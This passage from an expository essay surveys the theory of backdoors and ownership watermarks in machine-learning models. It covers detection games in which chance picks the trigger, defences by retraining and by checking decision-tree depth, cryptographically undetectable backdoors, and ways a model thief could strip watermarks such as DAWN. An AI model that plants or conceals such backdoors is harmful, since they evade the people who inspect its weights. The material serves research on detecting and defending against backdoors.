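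Photographs meet neither condition. Blending a truck photograph with a cat photograph gives a double exposure, which cameras rarely produce, and no known rule gives the label of a truck photograph from the labels of two random photographs. There is no natural way to add two sentences together, and a language model's reply to one prompt seldom follows from its replies to two unrelated ones. Flipped or paraphrased copies of a query are not random ordinary inputs, and a recognisable trigger may survive in all of them.

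A model that estimates a price from a few measurements might be nearly linear. But the thief could then fit a new linear model to a few dozen of the stolen model's answers at random inputs, using a method that tolerates outliers. This one-time step would remove the watermark without extra queries for every customer.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues do something similar for certain yes-or-no tasks, including those that a shallow decision tree can solve. Their method uses the suspect model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then estimates the importance of each from fresh labelled examples to produce a complete clean model. For functions that depend on about log n of n inputs, it is much faster than the known methods for learning from examples alone. It assumes that all combinations of input values are equally common.

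### When chance picks the trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a game in which the attacker does not choose the trigger:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x* but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
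4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each half of the time, and has to say which.

The random draw is essential. If the attacker knew x* before choosing f, the two functions could swap roles. For example, f could be 1 only at x*, and f* could be 1 only at some other random point. Either way, the defender would receive a function that is 1 at a single point, along with an input that looks random.

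If the defender has unlimited computing power, their best possible chance of winning is 1 minus a constant times d × ε, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the altered share. This chance is never less than one half. Defence therefore works when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The method takes a majority vote over newly trained models instead of noisy copies of the input. The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect model, trains a new model on them, and runs it on the suspicious input. The sample must be small enough that it usually contains none of the altered inputs. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if most of the new models label it differently from the suspect model.

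With d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, each sample contains about 200,000 inputs. According to the proof, about 920 new models are enough to give the defender a 98% chance of winning. The general learning method in the proof takes exponential time, but the same approach is efficient for classes that have a fast learning algorithm.

DAWN is the ownership check closest to the game, because its hash picks the triggers from the thief's pictures as if at random. But DAWN marks many pictures instead of one, and its owner cannot design the marked function because the thief trains it. Adi's scheme doesn't fit the game, because the owner chooses abstract pictures that ordinary customers would hardly ever send.

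The comparison suggests an attack on DAWN that needs no noise. The thief could train a second surrogate on the first one's answers to new pictures. If each false label affects only a small region around its own picture, the new training set should contain almost no false labels. The thief would need more pictures and another training run, but no more queries to the owner's API. The second surrogate might be less accurate, because it would learn the first one's ordinary mistakes.

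Christiano and colleagues also found a much faster defence for small decision trees when all inputs are equally likely. The defender only checks how many tests the tree applies before it gives an answer. A leaf reached after k tests receives a share 2⁻ᵏ of random inputs. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 0.1% of ordinary inputs can therefore reach a leaf more than 20 tests deep. A change that affects very few inputs needs a deep leaf in the original tree or in the altered one, so unusual depth is a warning sign. A thief who stole such a tree could use this check with almost no extra computation.

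The negative result favours the owner. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all programs of reasonable size. The proof uses a function whose answers look like random bits to anyone without a secret key. The attacker changes the answer at x* and scrambles the program so that nobody can efficiently tell the original from the altered version. Noise would not help the defender, because the answers to nearby inputs reveal nothing about the correct answer at x*. But nobody could learn this function from examples, so the result proves little about image classifiers, which rely on similar pictures often sharing a label.

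### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

The three-way proof does not apply to models that generate text or images. In classification, a party that can find the right label can also check a proposed one. When many outputs are acceptable, producing a good one can be harder or easier than recognising one. According to Głuch and colleagues, a 2025 result by Gluch and Goldwasser shows that, for some generative tasks, detecting a harmful input is strictly harder than using extra computation to correct the output. For such tasks, a thief might do better to correct every answer than to look for triggers.

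Newer constructions strengthen the owner's side. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* constructs backdoors that nobody with limited computing power can detect. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) builds backdoors from random Gaussian projections, which multiply the input by a matrix of random numbers. Lecture slides from MIT appear to describe the same construction. The weights of honest and backdoored models follow nearly the same distribution, so even unlimited computing power barely helps to tell them apart. For every input, the secret key yields a collision, a second input that the model treats almost the same. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, nobody without the key can find equally good collisions.

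An owner could in principle offer such pairs as evidence, and additive noise would not separate them. If the first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A, and x and x′ collide because A(x′ − x) is close to zero, then for any noise e,

A(x′ + e) − A(x + e) = A(x′ − x) ≈ 0.

The later layers receive almost the same numbers for both noisy inputs, so a majority vote should also return the same label for both, unless the vote is close. But the construction requires inputs of fixed precision, such as black-and-white pixels, and a thief could randomly flip some of those pixels instead of adding noise. Where x and x′ differ, flipping a pixel in both pictures reverses the sign of the difference, so the terms no longer cancel. Blurring also changes the difference and would probably break the collision. The owner's protection therefore depends on which disturbance the thief chooses, even when nobody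 can detect the backdoor in the weights.
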